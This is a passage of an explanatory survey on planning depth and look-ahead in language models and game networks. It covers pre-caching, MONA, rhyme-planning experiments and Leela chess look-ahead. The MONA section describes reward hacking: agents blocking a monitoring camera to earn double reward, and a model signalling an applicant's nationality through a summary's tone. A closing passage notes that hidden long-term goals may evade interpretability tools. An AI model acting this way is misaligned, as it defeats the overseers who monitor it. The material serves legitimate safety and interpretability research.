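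This is good evidence about what decoders of future tokens detect, but weaker evidence about how much the model prepares for later positions, because a pre-cached value need not resemble any later output. In the sine task, each stored sine is one of ten numbers in a later sum and predicts that sum poorly on its own. A linear map to future tokens could similarly miss an intermediate result in Gemma 2, even if later positions depended on it.

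Pre-caching therefore differs from planning depth, which requires a model to represent what it will output. A model that stores a sine for later has prepared for the future without doing this.

### A short horizon in grammar and a long one in path-finding

Some tasks may require more preparation than ordinary text does. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on different tasks and measured how much each model's processing of the prompt had in common with its later decisions.

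They compared the prompt's hidden states in every layer except the last with the last-layer hidden state from which the model chose a particular output token. Both contain too many numbers to compare directly, so they compressed each into a single code. An encoder network turns the hidden states into a vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned list of at most 1,024 vectors. A decoder is trained to rebuild the original hidden states from that entry, which forces the code to keep their main distinctions.

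Across many examples, the researchers counted how often each prompt code a occurred with each decision code b, and computed the *mutual information*:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log [ p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b)) ]

This measure is zero if the prompt code does not help predict the decision code, and it rises as one better predicts the other. The absolute values depend on the compression, so the researchers compared values only within the same task.

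In the first task, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar. The prompt codes shared the most information with the first decision, and about a fifth as much ten tokens later.

In the second task, the prompt listed the links of a network in random order, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. For paths of four points, the prompt codes shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate point than with the choice of the first. For paths of six points, the shared information stayed fairly high along the whole path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, where there is less uncertainty about which point comes next.

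They attribute the difference to what the tasks demand. In the grammar task, local rules largely determine the next token, while in the path task, a model that picks the first step without finding the rest may reach a dead end. The prompt codes also contained information about routes the model didn't take. Each network had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. On short paths, the codes shared about 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On long paths, where the model was right only 60% of the time, the ratio was about 1.5.

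The tasks also differ in how predictable their outputs are. The links in the prompt leave only two correct paths, so a record of the prompt carries a lot of information about every point on the path. A grammatical sentence can continue in many ways, and each token the model writes narrows down the later ones, so the prompt alone gives less information about a token ten places later. The mutual information could reflect this difference even if the model did the same amount of advance work in both tasks. The ratio for the unused path is harder to explain this way, because the prompt lists the decoy's links too.

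The researchers also trained models to predict several future tokens at once, which might be expected to lengthen the horizon. It made little consistent difference, although accuracy on long paths rose from 60% to 85%.

### MONA: a short horizon with far-sighted approval

In reinforcement learning, developers can set the horizon directly. Google DeepMind's *MONA* does this to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. The method targets hacks that take several steps, where an early action pays off only because of what the agent does later.

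Instead of the discounted return, a MONA agent learns to maximise only

r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. Training passes no reward back from later steps, so all the foresight has to come from the overseer. An action that sets up a later hack gets no extra reward unless the overseer thinks it is useful.

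One test environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want the agent to push in one box. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push in both for twice the reward.

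The researchers produced the approval by calculating the value of each state for an agent that behaves as intended. They varied the training horizon from one step to the whole episode. With accurate approval, the agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents with very short horizons could fail the task, but an intermediate horizon could still produce the intended behaviour.

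The project also trained neural networks in this environment. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the released data:

| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The approval in these runs came from an exact calculation that no real overseer could make. Heath replaced that calculation with a trained classifier. The best run had no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The classifier runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agents may not have learned enough to hack.

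The approval also must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In another MONA environment, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. When the approval came from scoring a frozen copy's decision, training again depended on the later outcome, and the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary.

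### A myopic objective and a myopic model

MONA makes the training objective myopic, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be myopic. According to the paper, the method removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't rule them out. A model may bring longer-term tendencies from earlier training, or from a character its developers gave it. A step that sets up a hack may also happen to look good in the short term. And as Carlsmith's gold-coin example showed, training can't select for a short-term goal over a long-term one, or the reverse, if both lead to the same rewarded behaviour.

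MONA limits planning across steps, so its effect on the planning horizon also depends on how long each step is. In its language-model environments, a single step can be an output of up to 4,096 tokens, and the model could plan far ahead within that output.

A longer training horizon does not always produce better long-term results. The paper gives a small decision problem in which an agent that optimises one step ahead earns 91, the highest possible total, while an agent that optimises two steps ahead earns −91. The one-step agent succeeds because the action that looks best immediately happens to be the best overall.

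Myopic training of language models stops losses on later tokens from adjusting the computations at earlier ones. This limits pre-caching, in which a model computes information at one token because it will help predict later tokens. The model still learns to imitate text by people who planned what they wrote, and the method doesn't determine how much weight the model would give to later outcomes if it acted as an agent.

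### Using these models to test reading methods

Models trained with known horizons would make good test cases for methods that try to read a horizon from hidden states, because researchers at least know what training rewarded. For most language models, nobody knows the true horizon, so there is nothing to check a reading against.

A myopically trained transformer can act as a control for claims about pre-caching. Wu and colleagues compared myopic and ordinary models on the sine task. The activity of individual units suggested that the myopic model was attempting a crude version of the ten-sine calculation instead of storing sines in advance. The same comparison could test decoders of future text. If a decoder worked equally well on both kinds of model, its success would not be evidence of pre-caching.

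To test methods for reading discounting, researchers could train several neural networks in Camera Dropbox with the same approval and change only the horizon. A method would have to order the networks by horizon from their hidden states. The hardest pair to tell apart would be two agents that behave identically. One would be a MONA agent with ideal approval. Its immediate reward equals the action value of a far-sighted agent, so it is a deliberately built version of the γ = 0 twin described earlier. The other would be trained over the full horizon with a reward for one box only. Both would push in one box, so a method that told them apart would have to be using something other than their behaviour.

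If a method finds no difference between two networks trained with different horizons, it may have missed a real difference, or the networks may have learned the same computation. Small environments make it easier to investigate which is true. In Camera Dropbox, researchers can calculate the exact value of every state for each training horizon, then check which set of values a network's hidden states match best.

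## Intervening on planned words: rhyme and grammar experiments

To test whether a model uses its representation of a later word, researchers can change that representation and see how the text changes, both at that word and in the words leading up to it. This is a stronger test than decoding the word from the model's hidden states, which doesn't show that the model uses it.

Rhyming couplets suit this test because the first line sets the sound the second must end on but not the words that lead to it. A model could *improvise*, writing whatever makes sense and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could pick the rhyme in advance and write a line that leads to it. Improvising is risky because few words both rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after "His hunger was like a starving".

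### The "grab it" couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, writes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered with a line about hunger that ended in "a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

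Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers needed units that are easier to interpret to trace the computation. Besides attention, each transformer layer has a step that processes each token separately. The researchers trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a separate network that imitates these steps using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once.

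The imitation is imperfect, so they added a correction wherever it differed from the original on this prompt, and they copied the original model's attention patterns. They could then calculate how strongly each active feature raised or lowered later features and the output. An *attribution graph* maps these influences for one output. They removed the weak links, grouped features with related meanings by hand and formed a hypothesis about what the model was doing. They tested it by changing those features in the original model.

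In the graph, the path back from "rabbit" led to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then raised the features that made the model end the line with "rabbit".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line in "a powerful habit" instead. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" there and added a feature for the unrelated word "green", taken from another poem, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. They repeated this second intervention at each token in turn, and it changed the last word only at the line break.

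The planned word also affected the words before it. In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features strengthened features that are normally active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features removed the comparison and produced wording that suited "habit".

The researchers then inserted "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model normally completed it with a line about a peaceful night. Inserting "green" changed that line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", while inserting "rabbit" produced one in which the moon lit the path of "a lone white rabbit". Some lines were less natural, such as one about a bot that "tried to be helpful and green". In a poem about rain, inserting "rabbit" produced a line ending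 in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

Inserting a word shows that the model can write towards a word it is given, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how often the model plans. Suppressing "rabbit" is more direct evidence of what the model does by itself, because the model had activated that feature without help. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

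Lindsey and colleagues also chose the couplet from among their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because their method holds features in the earlier layers at the values it predicts, so they treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Anthropic later reported the same planned "rabbit" in Claude Opus 4.6, using the natural language autoencoders described earlier.

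### Two conditions for planning

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic hasn't released the model's parameters. Hanna and Ameisen turned its logic into a definition and applied it to five open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to write that word, at some point after the next token.
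- *Backward planning*: the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" is an example of forward planning alone. A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation didn't shape the word in between.

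### An accountant

Grammar provides a very short test of both conditions. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant", and "an" is correct only because of the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, generate such descriptions, then filtered them by hand and rewrote some. The final set has 458 descriptions, of which 353 require "a" and 105 require "an".

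All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". Among the larger models, accuracy on the cases that required "an" rose with size, but only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of them right.

In the largest model, features for "accountant" and accounting were active at the word "is". They strengthened features that promote "an", which made "an" more likely. To find features for planned nouns automatically, the researchers searched those active at the last word of the prompt. They selected a feature if it directly promoted the planned noun or its beginning, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most.

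When a model had answered correctly, switching off the planning features lowered the probability of "an". When it had answered incorrectly, multiplying the features by five raised it sharply. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have an unreliable version of the same mechanism. Far fewer planning features were active when these models failed than when they succeeded. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

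Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a". The models seem to write "a" by default and to use the planned noun only when switching to "an". A correct "a" is therefore poor evidence of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model works backwards from the noun or whether the direction that represents "accountant" simply resembles the one that promotes "an". They changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could change, so most of it passes through intermediate features, which resemblance alone would not explain.

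Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word. Hanna and Ameisen answer it with a second task, in which the model is told that there were 5 dogs and 4 of them left, and has to continue the sentence "Now there". The correct continuation is "is 1 dog left", which is hardly a stock phrase. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models always chose "is", while smaller models mostly wrote "are".

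The smaller models could do the subtraction, because they still gave the right number when the researchers supplied the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They got the verb wrong on their own because the upcoming number didn't influence it. When the researchers supplied a wrong "is", larger models tended to write the wrong number, "1", to match it.

The mechanism extends unevenly to other languages. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found few planning features. Chinese requires a measure word before many nouns, a little like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten Chinese sentences, replacing one noun's features with another's produced the expected measure word in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest.

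These tasks show both kinds of planning, but over a very short distance. The planned noun or number comes immediately after the word it affects.

### Couplets in the same models

To test longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models the first lines of 985 couplets to complete. The largest of the five models produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

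The attribution graphs mostly looked like improvisation. In one couplet, the first line ended in "stayed" and the model ended the second with "shadows laid". The model showed little sign of a plan when it started the second line. About halfway through, features that indicate the approaching end of a line became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picked up features for the sound "-ayed". Amplifying the end-of-line signal early made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too soon, and suppressing it mostly stopped them from rhyming.

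The researchers then tested for forward planning. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and amplified those from an unrelated couplet. The largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a fairly strong effect because the model rhymes correctly only 60% of the time without the intervention.

The words in the middle of the line also changed, and in the larger models they changed more than random variation in the output would explain. To test whether the new words prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the steered model finish each one. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from either, so the new wording gave it no clear advantage. They conclude that the models plan forward in couplets, but that there is little evidence of backward planning.

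The researchers did find hints of planning over a few words. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they used such features to steer unrelated children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a phrase that fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, made sense and had phrasing adapted to it.

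Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training may do little to encourage planning. During training, a model predicts each word from the correct preceding text. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", the next prediction still follows "an", so the model never has to produce a noun that fits "a". Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output, might encourage more planning.

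### Steering towards a rhyme in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method that needs no transcoder. They tested 23 open models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ing", they collected 105 first lines and set aside 20 for testing. To steer from one sound to another, they added this vector at a single token:

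v = 1.5 × (average hidden state for the new sound − average hidden state for the old sound)

The averages come from the same layer and position in the remaining 85 lines for each sound. In all but two models, the steered couplets had the new rhyme about as often as ordinary couplets had the correct one. Those two were small models without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

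Steering could also change the middle of the line. Given a couplet's first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues measured whether a line leads towards its rhyme. They removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. For example, a model might have to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" without knowing that the word should rhyme with "brick". If it had built the line towards an "-ick" word, it should supply one more often than chance. All 23 models did so. The researchers estimated chance from how often words with the other nine sounds appeared. Steered lines led to the new sound about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

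This is evidence of backward planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, though the effect was weaker in smaller models. The test doesn't show how early in the line the preparation began, and changing one or two words near the end could be enough to beat chance. A model might also do well without preparing if it kept writing until a rhyming word happened to fit and then ended the line.

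The researchers also applied their method to questions with one-noun answers. For instance, steering a model from "elephant" towards "whale" should make it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. The nouns were harder to change. On questions that strongly suggested one answer, steered models wrote the other noun much less often than models did on questions that called for that noun.

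A small test on Gemma 3 27B checked whether steering changed the model's plan or only its grammar. The model read that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, then had to continue "Now there". Steering made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" themselves, the model never followed it with "1", so the steering had changed something about the planned number as well as the verb. This prompt was unusually responsive, though. Averaged over the test prompts, steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

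Steering towards a particular word was less effective than steering towards a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to make the second line end in "light" or "night", the probability of either word changed by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

### Whether the model uses the rhyme at the line break

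In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the planned words were active at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026) asked in *Where's the Plan?* whether open models use the same position, and compared probing with activation patching. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

The first experiment used ordinary text as a control. Probes predicted the tokens that three large models would write, and accuracy fell steadily for tokens further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, the probes were no better than a baseline that used only how common each token is.

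In couplets, the rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better. Some of this difference comes from the task, because the end of the first line narrows down the possible rhymes, while the eighth token of an ordinary sentence could be almost anything. Comparing positions within the same couplet is fairer. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break was clearly more accurate than one at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

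Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use this information. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They copied the hidden state at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the next line rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the next line ended in "someone would appear".

Only Gemma 3 27B used rhyme information stored at the line break. In its early layers, copying the last word's hidden state redirected the rhyme, but this effect dropped sharply around layer 30, just as copying the line break's hidden state began to work. Copying the line break's hidden state was most effective in layer 33, where it redirected the rhyme 63% of the time. In every other model it had almost no effect, and even replacing the line break's hidden states in all layers produced the new rhyme in at most 7% of cases. This was true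 even of Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, where the rhyme could be decoded with probes at that position.

The researchers traced the transfer in Gemma 3 27B to a few *attention heads*, the parallel units in an attention step that move information between tokens. They selected the five heads that attended most strongly from the line break to the last word of the first line. To isolate this route, they changed only that word's hidden state, recorded what the five heads sent to the line break, and inserted those signals into an otherwise normal run. This redirected the rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the full effect. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

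These percentages are imprecise because they come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. A separate steering experiment with much more data gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

Maar and colleagues also found that they could steer Gemma 3 27B at the line break, as well as Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect in the four couplets they examined. When they stopped later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the line break, the model could still rhyme by using the last word of the first line. It failed to rhyme when they blocked attention to both the line break and that word.

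### Planning in code

Code offers a different test of planning, because the right early choice often depends on what comes later. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied the small model Gemma 2 2B. They count a feature as part of a plan only if it promotes a specific later token. Suppressing the feature early must also change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the planned token, and make the planned token disappear.

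The researchers first tried the "grab it" couplet. Gemma 2 2B completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met their criteria. Some features tracked the sound of the rhyme, and others the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word. They conclude that the model improvised.

The researchers then took 60 short Python programming problems that the instruction-tuned version of the model had solved. In one, the model had to sort pairs of subjects and marks by the mark. It wrote a comma after `sorted(marks` so that it could add `key=lambda x: x[1]`, which tells Python to sort by the second item. A feature for the "1" was already active when the model chose the comma, eight tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests.

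In another problem, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Suppressing a feature for "sort" made it write a program that returned the largest single digit. That feature could represent the method of sorting as well as the word "sort", so the result is better evidence that the model had chosen an approach than that it had planned a particular token.

The researchers found planning in 13 of the 60 problems and improvisation in 11. They gave neither label to the other 36. In some cases, the supposedly planned token already appeared in the prompt, so the model might just have been copying it. In others, suppressing the feature produced nonsense, which could mean the intervention damaged the model rather than removed a plan.

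The model without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It did plan, but sometimes towards the wrong token. In one problem, it had competing plans for a "2" that belonged in the formula and a minus sign that didn't. Suppressing the minus sign led it to write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The comparison is small, and they had picked problems that the tuned model could solve, so the untuned model could only match it or do worse.

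### Why the results differ

The studies use the word "planning" for different things and look for it in different places.

| Study | Models | What counts as the plan in a couplet | Main result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A specific word | The planned word shapes the whole line |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Mostly a rhyme sound | The rhyme can change, but earlier words don't clearly prepare for it |
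| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | A rhyme sound | The rhyme can change, and earlier words lead towards it |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, up to 70 billion parameters | A rhyme sound | Only Gemma 3 27B uses the line break |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | A specific word | No plan in the one couplet tested |

A rhyme sound is a much weaker plan than a specific word. Dozens of words end in "-ight", and few of them call for the same wording earlier in the line. A model that represents "rabbit" in advance can prepare a comparison with a hungry animal. Nainani and colleagues don't count a sound as a plan, so a model that represents only the rhyme sound could fail their test and still pass the one used by Maar and colleagues.

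The position of the intervention matters just as much. Even an improvising model has to use the last word of the first line when it needs a rhyme, so changing the sound stored there affects the rhyme much as editing the poem would. A new rhyme after steering that word is therefore compatible with improvisation, unless the earlier words of the second line change to suit it. An effect at the line break is stronger evidence of planning, because the model must have moved the information there before starting the second line. But Gemma 3 27B may have moved only the sound there, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for particular words.

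Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models, as did Maar and colleagues, but the two groups disagree about backward planning. Their tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it finished the line, and strong steering towards the new sound could hide a small benefit from better wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and compared the results with chance, so even slight preparation could count as planning. Both results could be correct if the models adapt their wording a little, mostly near the end of the line.

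The results also depend on the model, but size alone doesn't explain the differences. Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use the line break, even though it is more than twice the size of Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause lies in the architecture or the training. All the open models in these studies are much less capable than today's leading models, so their failures to plan are weak evidence about current systems.

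The tools can also miss different things. A transcoder can miss a planned word if it has no feature for that word, and patching one position can miss a plan that the model stores across several. According to Maar and colleagues, the Claude study didn't analyse the last word of the first line. It therefore can't show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku also reads the rhyme from there.

### What a plan of about ten tokens implies

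These experiments measure planning depth directly. The strongest evidence shows a model representing a word seven or eight tokens before writing it and using it to choose the words in between. Studies of look-ahead in game-playing networks apply similar methods to moves instead of words.

Preparing a rhyme eight tokens ahead may seem to require a model to give weight to outcomes that far away. If so, this would suggest a fairly high discount factor, because a reward eight tokens away keeps about 43% of its weight with a factor of 0.9 per token but only about 0.4% with a factor of 0.5.

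But a model with γ = 0 could learn to do the same. Language models learn from text by people who often chose their rhymes in advance. A poet who has "rabbit" in mind is more likely to write "like a", so representing "rabbit" helps a model predict "like". Backward planning therefore helps with the current prediction, whereas pre-caching helps only with later ones.

The "rabbit" features at the line break might still involve pre-caching, since the model uses them several tokens later. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test whether these features also help predict the first word of the line. A model trained myopically, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, would be a useful comparison. If it also planned its rhymes at the line break, the plan wouldn't depend on a training signal from later tokens.

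To measure discounting, researchers would need to give a model a choice between outcomes at different times, such as whether to accept an awkward word now for a better rhyme at the end of the line. They would also need to know how much the model values a good rhyme compared with smooth wording, because a model that accepts the awkward word could have a strong preference for rhyme or only mild discounting.

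The time scope of a model's goals is harder to determine from these experiments than its planning horizon. A couplet is usually only part of a response, and the whole response normally falls within one training episode. A model might plan "rabbit" to finish the poem or to keep users choosing it next year, and the features at the line break could be identical in both cases.

The absence of a planned word doesn't rule out a long-term goal either. A model could work towards a distant outcome by choosing a useful next step each time, or by writing its plan in its reasoning, without storing any future word in its hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal may not produce a single revealing word from which to trace an attribution graph. They suggest tracing back from broader actions instead, such as a refusal or a particular piece of advice, but few researchers have tried this.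 Tracing is also slow. In 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

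## Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks

Games are a cleaner test of whether a plan has been decoded correctly than language is. A poem or a story can continue in many ways, so there is usually no single correct word to compare with a planned word decoded from a language model. In a game, the rules determine what each move leads to, and in a well-chosen puzzle only one sequence of moves wins. Researchers can score a decoded plan against that sequence, or against the moves the network goes on to make. They can also change one piece on the board and work out how the best plan should change.

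### Future moves in a chess network

Ruoss and colleagues built a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without a search procedure, but they left open whether it looks ahead within its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this question in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using a similar network from Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines. The engine normally combines the network with a search that tries out continuations, but Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one pass through its 15 layers. The network has about 109 million parameters and reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess without search.

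The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own hidden state in each layer. Its score for a move depends only on the final hidden states of the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that the network might store future moves in the same places.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" counts each player's turn as a separate move, so the "third move" is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network that finds the knight move by looking ahead should represent the rook's arrival on h4 before any piece has moved.

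A rule of thumb is enough to find a good move in many chess positions. To find positions that probably require look-ahead, the researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. They kept the puzzles that the full-size Leela network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not, which left about 22,500. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there. In the original set, the figure was 47%.

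Their first evidence comes from activation patching. For each puzzle, they generated small random changes to the board and selected ones that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network. They then copied the hidden state of one square from the changed board into a run on the original board. Doing this in layer 10 at the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

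The second line of evidence is an attention head in layer 12, L12H12, which often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time". When they set this one link to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had much less effect.

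Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. The researchers identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example puzzle, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the square the rook would come from. Across the puzzles, blocking the heads for the piece that makes the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

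The third line of evidence is a probe trained to predict where the third move would land. Given the first move's landing square, the probe compares that square's hidden state with every other square's and picks the best match. Using hidden states taken after layer 12, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

The experiment with piece heads is the hardest to explain without look-ahead. The network's choice of move depends on heads that compute which squares a rook on h4 could reach, although no rook is there yet. A sceptic could still argue that Leela has learned to sacrifice a knight when pieces are arranged a certain way around a king, and that h4 matters only as part of that arrangement.

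The researchers selected positions that are tactically difficult and that Leela gets right. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. The results therefore show a planning depth of at least three moves in some positions, but they don't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most groups of puzzles, but the size of the effect depended on the pattern of captures. The effect was strong when the opponent's preceding reply had captured the player's piece and the fifth move went to a new square. It was small when the fifth move landed on the same square as the opponent's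 preceding reply.

Attention head L12H12 followed the same pattern across moves one to three, three to five and five to seven. In some puzzles, it carried information directly from the fifth move's landing square to the first move's. Cruz infers that the network has learned a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance.

The evidence for look-ahead to the seventh move is weak. Patching had a small effect, and a probe for the landing square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. This limit applies to a single pass through 15 layers, and the full engine can search much further.

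The opponent's moves are another case where being able to decode information doesn't show that the network uses it. Probes could read the second and fourth moves from the hidden states with high accuracy, but patching their landing squares had no significant direct effect. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square at a time can't detect.

Jenner and colleagues tested only whether Leela follows one line of play. To find out whether it also considers a second line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which the network gave two different first moves a probability of at least 30% each and was confident about how both lines would continue. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line.

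This suggests that the network represents both lines and that both influence its choice. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the two first moves share most of the probability, so anything that lowers one move's probability automatically raises the other's. Cruz also can't rule out that sophisticated pattern matching explains the results.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

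These experiments used puzzles that Leela solves, but in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles it gets wrong. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the network's final output stage to the hidden states of an earlier layer. This gives the move the network would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

In many puzzles that the network fails, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first and a later layer replaced it. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and found 8,648 of them using much the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues. About 46% end in checkmate, and around half of those require looking only as far as the player's next move.

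In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the network's first choice after the last attention step, and only the final processing step removed it. This makes it less likely that an earlier layer had picked the move by luck, though that might sometimes happen. The researchers also repeated the three earlier tests. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and cutting one link in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

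The look-ahead therefore seemed to work, but it didn't determine the move. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles. In 68.3% of them, the network played a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. The researchers suspected the network had learned a general preference for safe play, which usually helps but is wrong in these positions.

To test this, they used formulas from an older chess program to score how each legal move would change king safety and threats. For each layer, they then averaged these scores, weighted by the probability the layer gave each move. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

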